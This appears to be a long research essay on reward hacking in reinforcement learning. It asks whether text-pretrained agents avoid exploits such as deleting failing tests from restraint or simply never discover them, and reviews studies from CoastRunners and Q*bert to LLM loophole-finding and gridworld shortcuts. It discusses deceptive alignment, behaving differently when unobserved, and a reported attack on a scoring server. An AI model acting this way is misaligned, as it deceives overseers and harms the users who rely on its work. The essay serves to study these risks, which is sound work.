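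The reward constrains motives much less than it constrains actions. Suppose three agents in the invoice task all notice that they could delete the failing tests, but repair the rounding function instead. One does so because deleting the tests would leave the customer with wrong invoices. Another expects a reviewer to compare the old test file with the new one. The third finds the repair easier. All three receive a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favor any of these motives over the others.

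The motives would come apart if the situation changed:

| Why the agent leaves the tests alone | If no reviewer will look | If the repair becomes very difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them would harm the customer | Still leaves them alone | Still leaves them alone |
| A reviewer would notice | May delete them | Still leaves them alone |
| The repair is easier | Still leaves them alone | May delete them |

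The table assumes that each agent has only one motive. The behaviour of an agent with several motives would be harder to interpret, and a change of situation might affect an agent's motives as well as its behaviour.

The agent that finds the repair easier fails the fourth condition, because it has no disposition against deleting the tests. The agent that expects a reviewer comes closer to meeting it, because it has a reason not to delete them, but its disposition is against getting caught. McDowell would say that it lacks the relevant virtue, since he holds that an act doesn't manifest kindness if the person needed some extraneous incentive, such as a good reputation. For the same reason, this agent doesn't show restraint in the sense used here. Its good record isn't a case of non-discovery either, so ruling out non-discovery doesn't establish restraint.

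Riché and colleagues see both a danger and an opportunity in how loosely the reward constrains motives. Developers may be able to influence why a model acts without preventing it from taking highly rewarded actions. The researchers worry that preventing those actions could lead to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims. If the reward does constrain motives this loosely, two text-pretrained agents could have the same hacking rate and the same awareness of the exploit but behave differently when nobody is checking.

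A model might also avoid exploring some actions on purpose. Their absence from its rollouts would then reflect a choice instead of a failure to discover them.

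## How text pretraining steers what an agent tries

The argument from non-discovery starts from the premise that pretraining on human text concentrates an agent's exploration on strategies people would find plausible. The evidence for this comes from people playing video games, agents guided by a language model, and language models acting as agents themselves.

### People who know what a key is for

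Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game where the player must pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game to hide various familiar clues, keeping the rules and the shortest route the same. For each version, they asked 120 new players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal.

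| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |

When the researchers hid all of these visual clues at once, players took about 20 minutes and moved almost at random. They explored less efficiently but much more widely. In the original game, players had stayed out of most of the game because they knew what keys are for. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door, whereas only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

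To check that the redrawn games weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions. The agent had no knowledge of keys or ladders, and hiding the objects' identities made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its network design builds in the assumption that similar-looking things are similar. So an agent that has never seen human data still has some exploration prior.

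These results show that prior knowledge narrows exploration, but not that it makes people miss anything worth finding. Dubey and colleagues tested that separately with a simple game containing a robot, a princess and several invisible rewards. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This is close to the pattern that the premise predicts, but the players may also have hurried because they were told to finish quickly, as players in the main experiments were.

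### Language as a guide for another agent

People learn about keys from much more than reading, so we also need evidence about the effect of text. Text can influence exploration in at least three ways. Researchers can use language to describe what an agent encounters, so that the agent can tell what is new. They can have a language model propose goals for a separate agent. Or the language model can be the agent, as it is in the matched comparison.

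Many exploration methods give an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Almost everything is new if you look closely enough, so an agent could collect that bonus forever by watching leaves move on a tree. Measuring novelty through language can avoid this, because a description such as "a tree" stays the same however the leaves move. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) credit Mu and colleagues (2022) and Tam and colleagues (2022) with this approach, but object that such an agent can still waste its time, for instance by trying every arrangement of furniture in a house. Which changes count as new also depends on the vocabulary of the descriptions. If the description of a folder lists only file names, the agent gets no bonus for changing a byte inside the test file.

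Du and colleagues wanted to steer agents towards things people would consider worth doing. Their method, ELLM, repeats four steps:

1. A captioning program describes the agent's current situation in words, such as "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond."
2. A language model reads the description and lists some goals.
3. ELLM removes any goals that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
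4. The agent acts, a second captioning program describes what it did, and the agent earns a reward if this description is close enough in meaning to one of the remaining goals.

To measure closeness, a separate network converts each phrase into a vector, E, and ELLM takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If d describes what the agent did and g₁ to gₘ are the remaining goals, the reward is

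$$R = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta_i & \text{if } \max_i \Delta_i > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \Delta_i = \frac{E(d)\cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(d)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_i)\rVert}$$

and T is a threshold that the researchers choose. An agent that chops a tree when the language model has proposed "chop tree" earns close to the maximum of 1.

The bias towards human goals was deliberate. Du and colleagues wanted goals that were varied, suited the situation, and were likely among those people care about. They illustrated the last of these with "drink water > walk into lava".

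The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They replaced its all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones such as drinking a furnace. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, suggested goals to the agent. Of these suggestions, 64.9% were sensible and achievable, 16.4% defied common sense, 13.6% didn't suit the situation and 5.0% were impossible in the game. The ELLM agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that pursued only novelty and about nine for an agent given a perfect list of goals.

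Some of this guidance came from the researchers' prompt rather than from Codex's pretraining. Six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agent a reward appeared in the prompt's two worked examples. In a preliminary test with fewer examples but more detailed instructions, the sensible share of suggestions fell to 34.1%, yet the agent explored about as well as before. One of those instructions was to avoid suggesting anything undesirable, so pretraining does not explain all of the agent's sensible behavior.

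The method also produced a clear case of non-discovery rather than restraint. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the ELLM agent needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

In Housekeep, a simulated home, a robot had to put five misplaced objects where people would normally keep them. The researchers asked the language model a yes-or-no question about every combination of object and place. It correctly rejected at least 87% of the wrong places in each of four tasks, but recognised only between 50% and 87.5% of the right ones. During its own pretraining, the robot put more objects in the right place with ELLM than with the novelty-based methods in three of the four tasks. The gains were largest in the two tasks where the language model answered most accurately. Some of the language model's answers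 that counted as mistakes were reasonable, such as saying that a vase belongs on the living-room table.

ELLM tests the premise only indirectly, because its agent learned from scratch and only the language model advising it was pretrained on text. The advice also changed the agent's rewards. An agent that is rewarded for drinking water but not for walking into lava has a reason to prefer water, whatever it would have tried on its own.

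Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, used a language model's knowledge in a way that avoids this problem. Their method gives every state s a score φ(s), based on the language model's feedback, and pays the agent an extra reward for moving from s to a better-scoring state s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

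Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up these extra rewards over a whole attempt, the score of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the attempt would otherwise earn a total of G, it now earns

$$G' = G - \phi(s_0)$$

where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't affect where it starts, so whichever strategy was best before is still best. Only the speed of learning changes, and Zhang and colleagues note that badly chosen scores can slow it down.

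This shows precisely how text can delay discovery without changing what the reward favours. Suppose φ is high when the agent has the rounding function open and low when it has the test file open. The agent will tend to look at the rounding function first, and it might finish training before it edits any tests. But the scores would not change how much deleting the tests earns relative to repairing the program. Any reluctance to open the test file would come from the scores, not from a view about cheating.

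Later goal-guided methods restrict more directly what an agent can try. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a reusable program that chooses and ranks goals. The language model also decides which actions fit each goal, and the method blocks the rest by making their probability practically zero. Because a strict block could stop the agent from learning, they varied its strength. The block is off at the start of training, reaches full strength 40% of the way through, and is off again from 80% onwards. They report that the method equalled or beat earlier ones, including ELLM, in two versions of Crafter.

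*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to letting a language model write an exploration prior directly. Ordinary algorithms explore by occasionally picking an action at random, with equal probabilities. Hao and colleagues had a language model set those probabilities after reading a summary of the agent's last episode. Across 15 Atari games, this raised the mean score relative to human players by 37.27% and the median by 13.84%. The researchers had picked games that the ordinary algorithm could already learn reliably. In three games where they compared different language models, GPT-4o guided exploration less well than the smaller GPT-4o mini. They speculate that it settled on specific actions too readily, leaving too little to chance.

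### When the language model is the agent

In the matched comparison, no separate adviser stands between the text and the agent. The pretrained network writes each attempt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a complete attempt y at a task x is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_L \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{L-1})$$

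When an exploit requires several unusual choices, their probabilities multiply. If it requires three, and the network makes each one time in 20, the exploit will appear in about one attempt out of 8,000.

Reinforcement learning for language models is usually on-policy, which means that the network learns only from attempts it has just produced. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Attempt i has the advantage

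$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and the update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, the rewards don't differ and the network learns nothing about what would have worked. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. Once an agent repairs the rounding function every time, even a rollout that deletes the tests gains no advantage over the honest ones.

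Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the pretrained prior both helps and hinders exploration. An attempt that strays far from what the network normally writes will probably be nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes such attempts even rarer. But without the prior, the network would hardly ever earn a reward, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token commands and very few of them do anything.

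An agent trained without human data that had to spell out its commands token by token would probably find neither the exploit nor the honest repair. For a fair comparison, both agents would need either a small set of actions they can use from the start or training in the commands first. Teaching the commands with demonstrations would give both agents part of the same exploration prior.

The pretrained prior also includes ideas that aren't sensible. Yue and colleagues observed that base models without examples to follow often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but still solved hard problems if they had enough attempts. A base model's likely outputs cover only part of what it could write, but they are much messier than what a competent programmer would do.

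### Can training get beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning can only select from what a base model already does, then pretraining determines most of what the agent will ever discover. Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, this measure picks up abilities that a model rarely shows. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

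Training improved the models' results with one attempt but worsened them with many. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems and tested it on others, its success rate rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. On a mathematics exam called AIME24, another trained version of the model solved 19 problems, and the base model solved those and four more. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved only one that its starting model hadn't.

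Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 grade-school questions that the base model rarely got right, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. The researchers also made the trained models' outputs as random as the base models', but this didn't restore the lost coverage, so more varied text isn't enough to bring back strategies that training has made unlikely.

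Yue and colleagues found that distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve by training it on a stronger model's solutions. So a text-pretrained agent's exploration prior may not come only from pretraining, because a developer can add to it with another model's transcripts. If those transcripts contain exploits, the agent may know them before reinforcement learning begins.

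Others dispute that reinforcement learning is confined to the base model's abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the limit as depending on the base model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike those in training, though progress stalled on others. It also cites evidence that long training can exploit common solutions at first and later make rare, well-rewarded ones more likely.

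*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the measure that Yue and colleagues used. Repeated training on problems that a model can already solve may lower its overall score at 256 attempts, even while the model learns to solve new ones. The researchers tracked the problems that the model could not solve at first and found that a non-trivial fraction became solvable during training. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Updating on problems that the model solved more often could produce progressively larger declines.

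The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because failing 256 times doesn't mean success is impossible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training may have made such rare successes common, which would count as a new ability by one standard and as amplifying an old one by another.

*SAGE* (2026), a method for guiding exploration, is subject to the strictest form of the limit, since it can't produce any attempt to which its reference model gives zero probability. This matters little in practice, because language models normally give every token some probability, unless sampling cuts off the unlikely ones. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. For the argument about exploits, it is therefore more useful to know how many rollouts an exploit takes to appear than whether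 it could ever appear.

What an agent learns to try also depends on whether it can complete an exploit once it has started. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which training succeeds if the base model is likely enough to choose the correct step, and otherwise settles on a poor strategy that sometimes produces the right answer. Something similar could happen in the invoice task. Opening the test file earns reward only if the agent then makes the right edit. An agent that is bad at making that edit may learn to avoid the exploit and open the program file instead, because that at least sometimes leads to a repair.

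*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between keeping rare but useful strategies, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly strengthens reliable strategies, and discovering new ones requires something more, such as search, tools or distillation. Agents often have search and tools, so results from mathematics problems may understate what they can discover. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model new experience.

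*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) proposes a simple way to get a model to try unfamiliar reasoning. A second model writes the beginning of a solution, and the model in training finishes it. If it succeeds, the reward makes that line of reasoning more likely in future. Text in a real folder may accidentally guide an agent in a similar way. For example, a comment saying that the expected totals are out of date could lead the agent to edit the test file, even if it would almost never have opened that file otherwise.

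### Settling too early

Language models also tend to stop exploring too soon within a single attempt. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in three hidden environments. In HillSearch, the models had to find the highest point of an unknown curve with many moderate peaks and a single tall, narrow one. In TreeSearch, some branches began with good rewards but offered little more later, while others began badly and improved. In MaxSatSearch, the models set a list of variables to true or false and learned only how many hidden conditions they had satisfied. A high score required one particular combination.

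The researchers compared the models with heuristics only a few lines long. For HillSearch, the heuristic spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. These are the scores with 36 queries, as a share of the maximum possible:

| Model or method | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
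| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Simple heuristic | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Qwen model at TreeSearch, and reasoning before answering made GPT-5 mini worse at all three tasks. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed, it would reach a moderate peak and keep querying nearby points, or enter a branch of the tree and follow it to the end regardless of its quality. But with 60 queries, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 0.95 on TreeSearch, close to the heuristic's 0.97. Models newer than GPT-5 may also explore better.

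Early commitment would help explain why an agent that begins by editing the rounding function never considers the test file. But this experiment doesn't show that human text caused the early commitment. The study included no models pretrained on other data, and the researchers designed the heuristics for these tasks and deliberately set the traps. A network pretrained on telescope records might also get stuck on the first moderate peak.

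Reinforcement learning may also undo some of the damage. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that models did better when they split a fixed number of queries across several independent runs and kept the best result, even though they had proved that this can't improve on an ideal single run. Each new run gives the model another chance to make a different first choice. Training involves thousands of rollouts, so an agent that gets stuck in one needn't get stuck in the next. This helps less when the prior is so concentrated that nearly all rollouts start the same way.

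### What lies outside the familiar region

Text can steer exploration towards things people would consider sensible, at least when researchers use it for that purpose. What a language model tries on its own also depends heavily on its pretraining. None of these experiments shows that the strategies agents leave untried are the harmful ones.

Most of what a guided agent skips is useless. The 260 actions in the modified Crafter include attacking water and drinking a furnace, and an agent that never tries them misses nothing. The invisible rewards in the princess game were worth having, but collecting them wouldn't have been cheating. The wood pickaxe was also an innocent omission, though an odd one, since making a pickaxe is among the first things Minecraft players learn to do. A language model can miss an idea that is common in human writing, so asking what people would find implausible isn't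 enough to find the gaps in an agent's exploration.

Language can also lead an agent towards rewards it hasn't earned. In one test of ELLM, Du and colleagues replaced the perfect descriptions of the agent's actions with captions from a trained model. The agent could then be rewarded for things it hadn't done, often because the caption shared a word such as "wood" or "stone" with the goal. An agent following human goals could easily collect these mistaken rewards.

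Narrower exploration can make exploits either rarer or more common. Suppose a task allows 1,000 strategies, ten of which are exploits. An agent that picks one strategy at random for each rollout will use an exploit in 1% of its rollouts. A text-pretrained agent that divides its attempts equally among 100 familiar strategies will never use an exploit if none of the ten is familiar. If eight of them are, it will use an exploit in 8% of its rollouts, eight times as often as the random agent.

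## Exploits found with and without text pretraining

Text pretraining can lead an agent to find fewer exploits or more, depending on what the exploits are like. The argument from non-discovery requires that some exploits fall outside the strategies that human text makes likely, and that other agents find them. Agents with no training on text found several of the best-known exploits.

### Three exploits found from scratch

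OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the most famous exploit, found by an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would race well, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

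DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make the real goal easier to learn. Unlike the extra rewards that Zhang and colleagues used, these points don't cancel out over an attempt, so circling became the best strategy.

Most people wouldn't have tried this, because they would have assumed the point was to finish the race. OpenAI relies on that assumption when it suggests training on human demonstrations, since an agent that imitated people would try to finish too. But video game players who care about points often stay in one place to collect items that keep reappearing, and a language model's training text probably describes them doing it.

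Q*bert provides a better example of something people had missed. In this Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network to play it with an evolution strategy, an old and very simple search method. They started from about 1.7 million random parameters and repeated three steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to the parameters of each.
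2. Let each copy play one game.
3. Move the original network towards a weighted average of the 50 copies that scored highest.

As a formula, the third step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where θ stands for the parameters, εⱼ is the noise in the copy that came jth, wⱼ is a weight that is larger for better copies, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy always takes the action that its network rates highest, so the exploration comes from altered parameters rather than from occasional random moves. An altered copy can play in an odd way for a whole game.

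The search found two exploits. In one, the agent waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows it to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, this costs the agent a life but earns enough points for a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, but say the game fails to count the lost life. They add that this bug was already known, so it can't be an example of something only a machine would find.

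In the other exploit, the agent completes the first level in a particular way and then hops around, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game makes the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know about this bug after decades of play. Any player could have made those jumps, but there was no obvious reason to try them.

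The bug was also hard to find and hard to use. The three training runs in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' main experiment ended with average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, which suggests that only one had found it. With a fifth of the training time, the best of the three averaged 8,000. Like von Wright's man fumbling with the complicated lock, even the network that had learned the exploit did not use it reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

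The third exploit comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of agents in an arena with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. The hiders earned a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents earned no reward for touching the objects.

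After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box moved with an agent that was standing on it and gripping it.

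Children would think of shelters and ramps. Riding the box is different, because anyone who has stood on a box knows that you can't drag it along from on top. That knowledge would have discouraged someone from trying a strategy that worked. It's debatable whether this is an exploit, since it violates the designers' idea of physics but the seekers still achieve the object of the game by finding the hiders.

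The seekers also tried the more human idea, using the ramps, first. They took up box riding only after the hiders had made the ramps useless near the shelter. An opponent can therefore push an agent into unfamiliar strategies, and a safeguard might do the same. The seekers needed more than 6,000 times as many games to discover box riding as there were rollouts in the average training run that Deng and colleagues collected. An agent that needs that much practice to find an exploit won't find it in a normal training run, whatever its pretraining.

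### What the stories leave out

We can't tell from such stories how often agents without text find exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work on simulated evolution for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had little reason to send in a run that found nothing, so the 32 stories could have come from 1,000 experiments or from 100,000.

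The Atari study is less selective because it reports results for all eight games tested. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported finding a bug only in Q*bert. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. This strategy scored much better than random play and was hard for the search to improve on. So agents that start from scratch also settle early on the first strategy that works. They explore differently from people, but not necessarily more widely.

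It is also hard to judge afterward whether a person would have tried an exploit. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes a surprising result look predictable once somebody has explained it, which would lead us to overestimate how many of these exploits people would have found. Choosing the stories for their surprise would lead us to underestimate it, because that leaves out exploits everybody expected.

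Still, there is good reason to expect some exploits to lie where people don't look, because people design the tasks. In one of the stories, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point, which their model didn't rule out. They corrected the model, and the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues explain that when experts write a scoring rule, they don't exclude solutions they consider too ridiculous to need excluding. Designers close the loopholes they think of, so the ones left in a carefully guarded task will tend to be those that nobody thought of.

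But an agent can reach a strange exploit for reasons unrelated to its lack of human data. In 1997, students in Texas held a competition for programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the winning network's output format could produce enormous coordinates. In a matched comparison, the agents with and without text pretraining would have the same output format, so both might make that move.

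None of these agents had pretraining on non-human data either. They started from random parameters or from a population of simulated creatures. A network pretrained on telescope records would start with learned tendencies, and nobody knows whether those would lead it towards bugs like the one in Q*bert. The stories make it plausible that agents without text pretraining find exploits that people miss, but they don't establish that the agent pretrained on non-human data would.

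### Exploits that require reading

Text-pretrained agents find exploits that an agent without text pretraining could hardly reach. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in which a language model tries to do well under a set of regulations. They based 32 on real rules whose loopholes regulators or courts had since addressed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 are copies of those set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

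The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model works out which actions the plan involves and how many points they earn. The system then turns each successful loophole into a new rule against it, which the model sees in the next round. A plan's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it breaks a rule against an earlier loophole or is malformed} \\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it is valid but doesn't beat the best score so far} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it is valid and beats the best score so far} \end{cases}$$

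where q is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the plan ranks within its group of six. The reward therefore favours finding something new once a new rule has closed the old loophole.

In one setting, the model seeks engagement on social media, with points for views and penalties for removed posts and suspended accounts. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with iterative prompting, in which the same model sees the same growing list of rules but its parameters never change. The best score from iterative prompting was 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that.

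This looks like strong evidence that training takes a model far beyond its starting ideas, but the other results are less dramatic. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts, usually 60 per setting:

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the untrained model | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
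| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Here "untrained" means without the study's reinforcement learning. The untrained model found more than half of the real loopholes by itself and did better than the trained model in the invented worlds, so most of these exploits were already easy to find before training. A few very profitable plans could account for the 25-fold gap in points, which also depends on how the second language model scores the plans.

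The model needed to know a lot to write these plans. In a setting about airline tickets, one plan was to look for "hidden city" fares, where the traveller books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection because that is cheaper than flying there directly. The plan also included taking only carry-on luggage, since the airline would send a checked bag to the final destination, and keeping frequent flyer accounts away from such bookings. It matched nine of the ten fixes that airlines and regulators had made. An agent pretrained on spectra would have to learn what an airline is before it could form such a plan.

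Part of that advantage, however, comes from the test's design. Each setting has a fixed list of actions, and Liu and colleagues hid this list from the model so that it couldn't search for loopholes by trying combinations. An agent without language can't write a plan. If it could instead choose directly from a list of, say, 20 actions, there would be about a million combinations, and an agent that tried enough of them might find a profitable one without understanding what the actions mean. The exploits an agent can reach therefore depend on the interface as well as on pretraining.

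The study provides little evidence about whether the model was willing to do wrong. The model was instructed to pursue a high score, so looking for gaps in the rules was arguably part of its task. When the researchers later asked it to judge its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, so it may not have seen the rest as cheating.

Agents that know about software can find another set of exploits. METR reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how their scorer worked. It is hard to imagine an agent doing this by haphazard exploration if it first had to discover what a server was.

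### Text that describes the exploit

Pretraining text may describe the exploit itself as well as supply background knowledge. Liu and colleagues took their real loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, which are the kinds of writing that language models learn from. In the setting about American drug patents, the first loophole to emerge during training was repeatedly delaying cheaper competitors, a practice Congress restricted in 2003. Next came paying competitors to stay out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to challenge in 2013, and then tactics that only unpassed bills address. Liu and colleagues regard this order as a tendency, not a rule. One possible explanation is that people have written more about the older loopholes, though the study didn't test it.

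Remembering particular loopholes can't be the whole explanation. The invented worlds keep the structure of the planted loopholes but remove every reference to real institutions, and no method found a smaller share of the loopholes in those worlds. The model must have been able to recognise the general pattern, such as a reward for closing cases that encourages people to close the same case twice. It could have learned that pattern from text, because people have long complained about badly chosen targets.

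An exploit that was once available only to agents without text pretraining may also become easier for text-pretrained agents to find after it is published. The big Q*bert bug was unknown when the evolution strategy found it, but it has since appeared in papers and videos. The same is true of the boat in the lagoon and the ride on the box. A language model trained today may have read about all three. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the objectives of their grid worlds because a model that recognised a well-known problem might just follow the behaviour recommended in the literature.

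If an exploit is widely discussed, a text-pretrained agent is more likely to think of it, so a low hacking rate is better evidence of restraint. This applies to deleting failing tests, but not to the stray byte that crashes the test program. Even so, an agent trained on text about an exploit may not think of it during a task, like the woman who never thinks of her neighbour's spare key. Text can also teach an attitude toward an exploit. A forum post that explains how to delete the tests may call it cheating or present it as a handy trick, and researchers can study how this framing affects models by training them on documents about exploits.

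### Settling on the nearest reward

Narrow exploration can also keep an agent from finding strategies that we want it to find. Çağatan and Zhao provide the most direct evidence of this in agents that learned from text. They adapted nine problems from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that other researchers published in 2017, so that language models could read each grid as text. In some problems, the agent can see one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

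Two of these problems haven't come up yet. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square that costs the agent points only if a supervisor is present, but a safe agent should avoid the square in either case. In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water plants but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. Boat Race is the simplified race with arrow-marked squares. Four models played 100 games of each without any training on them. The table gives the average visible reward, followed by the hidden score:

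| Model | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In Boat Race, the highest possible hidden score is roughly 45 to 50, so only Qwen3-235B-Thinking did what the designers wanted, which was to complete laps of the track. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two squares, stepping onto an arrow to collect the reward and then stepping back. In one recorded game, it carried on even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. This closely resembles what the boat in CoastRunners did, so pretraining on human text doesn't always keep an agent from finding an exploit, because it can find some just by going after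 the nearest reward.

The models hadn't been told the aim of the race, which could explain the looping. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

They then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly at everything and showed no gap between visible reward and hidden score. After training on Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The model with 14 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, the trained models of every size settled into the two-square loop.

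Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' early competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward almost immediately, so training reinforces that behaviour before the model has found anything better. They tried several remedies. Asking the model to consider unexplored areas made it explore more at first, but it adopted the shortcut in Absent Supervisor as soon as it found it. Neither showing it more of its own history nor judging each step separately helped. A small reward for unpredictable output changed nothing important, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

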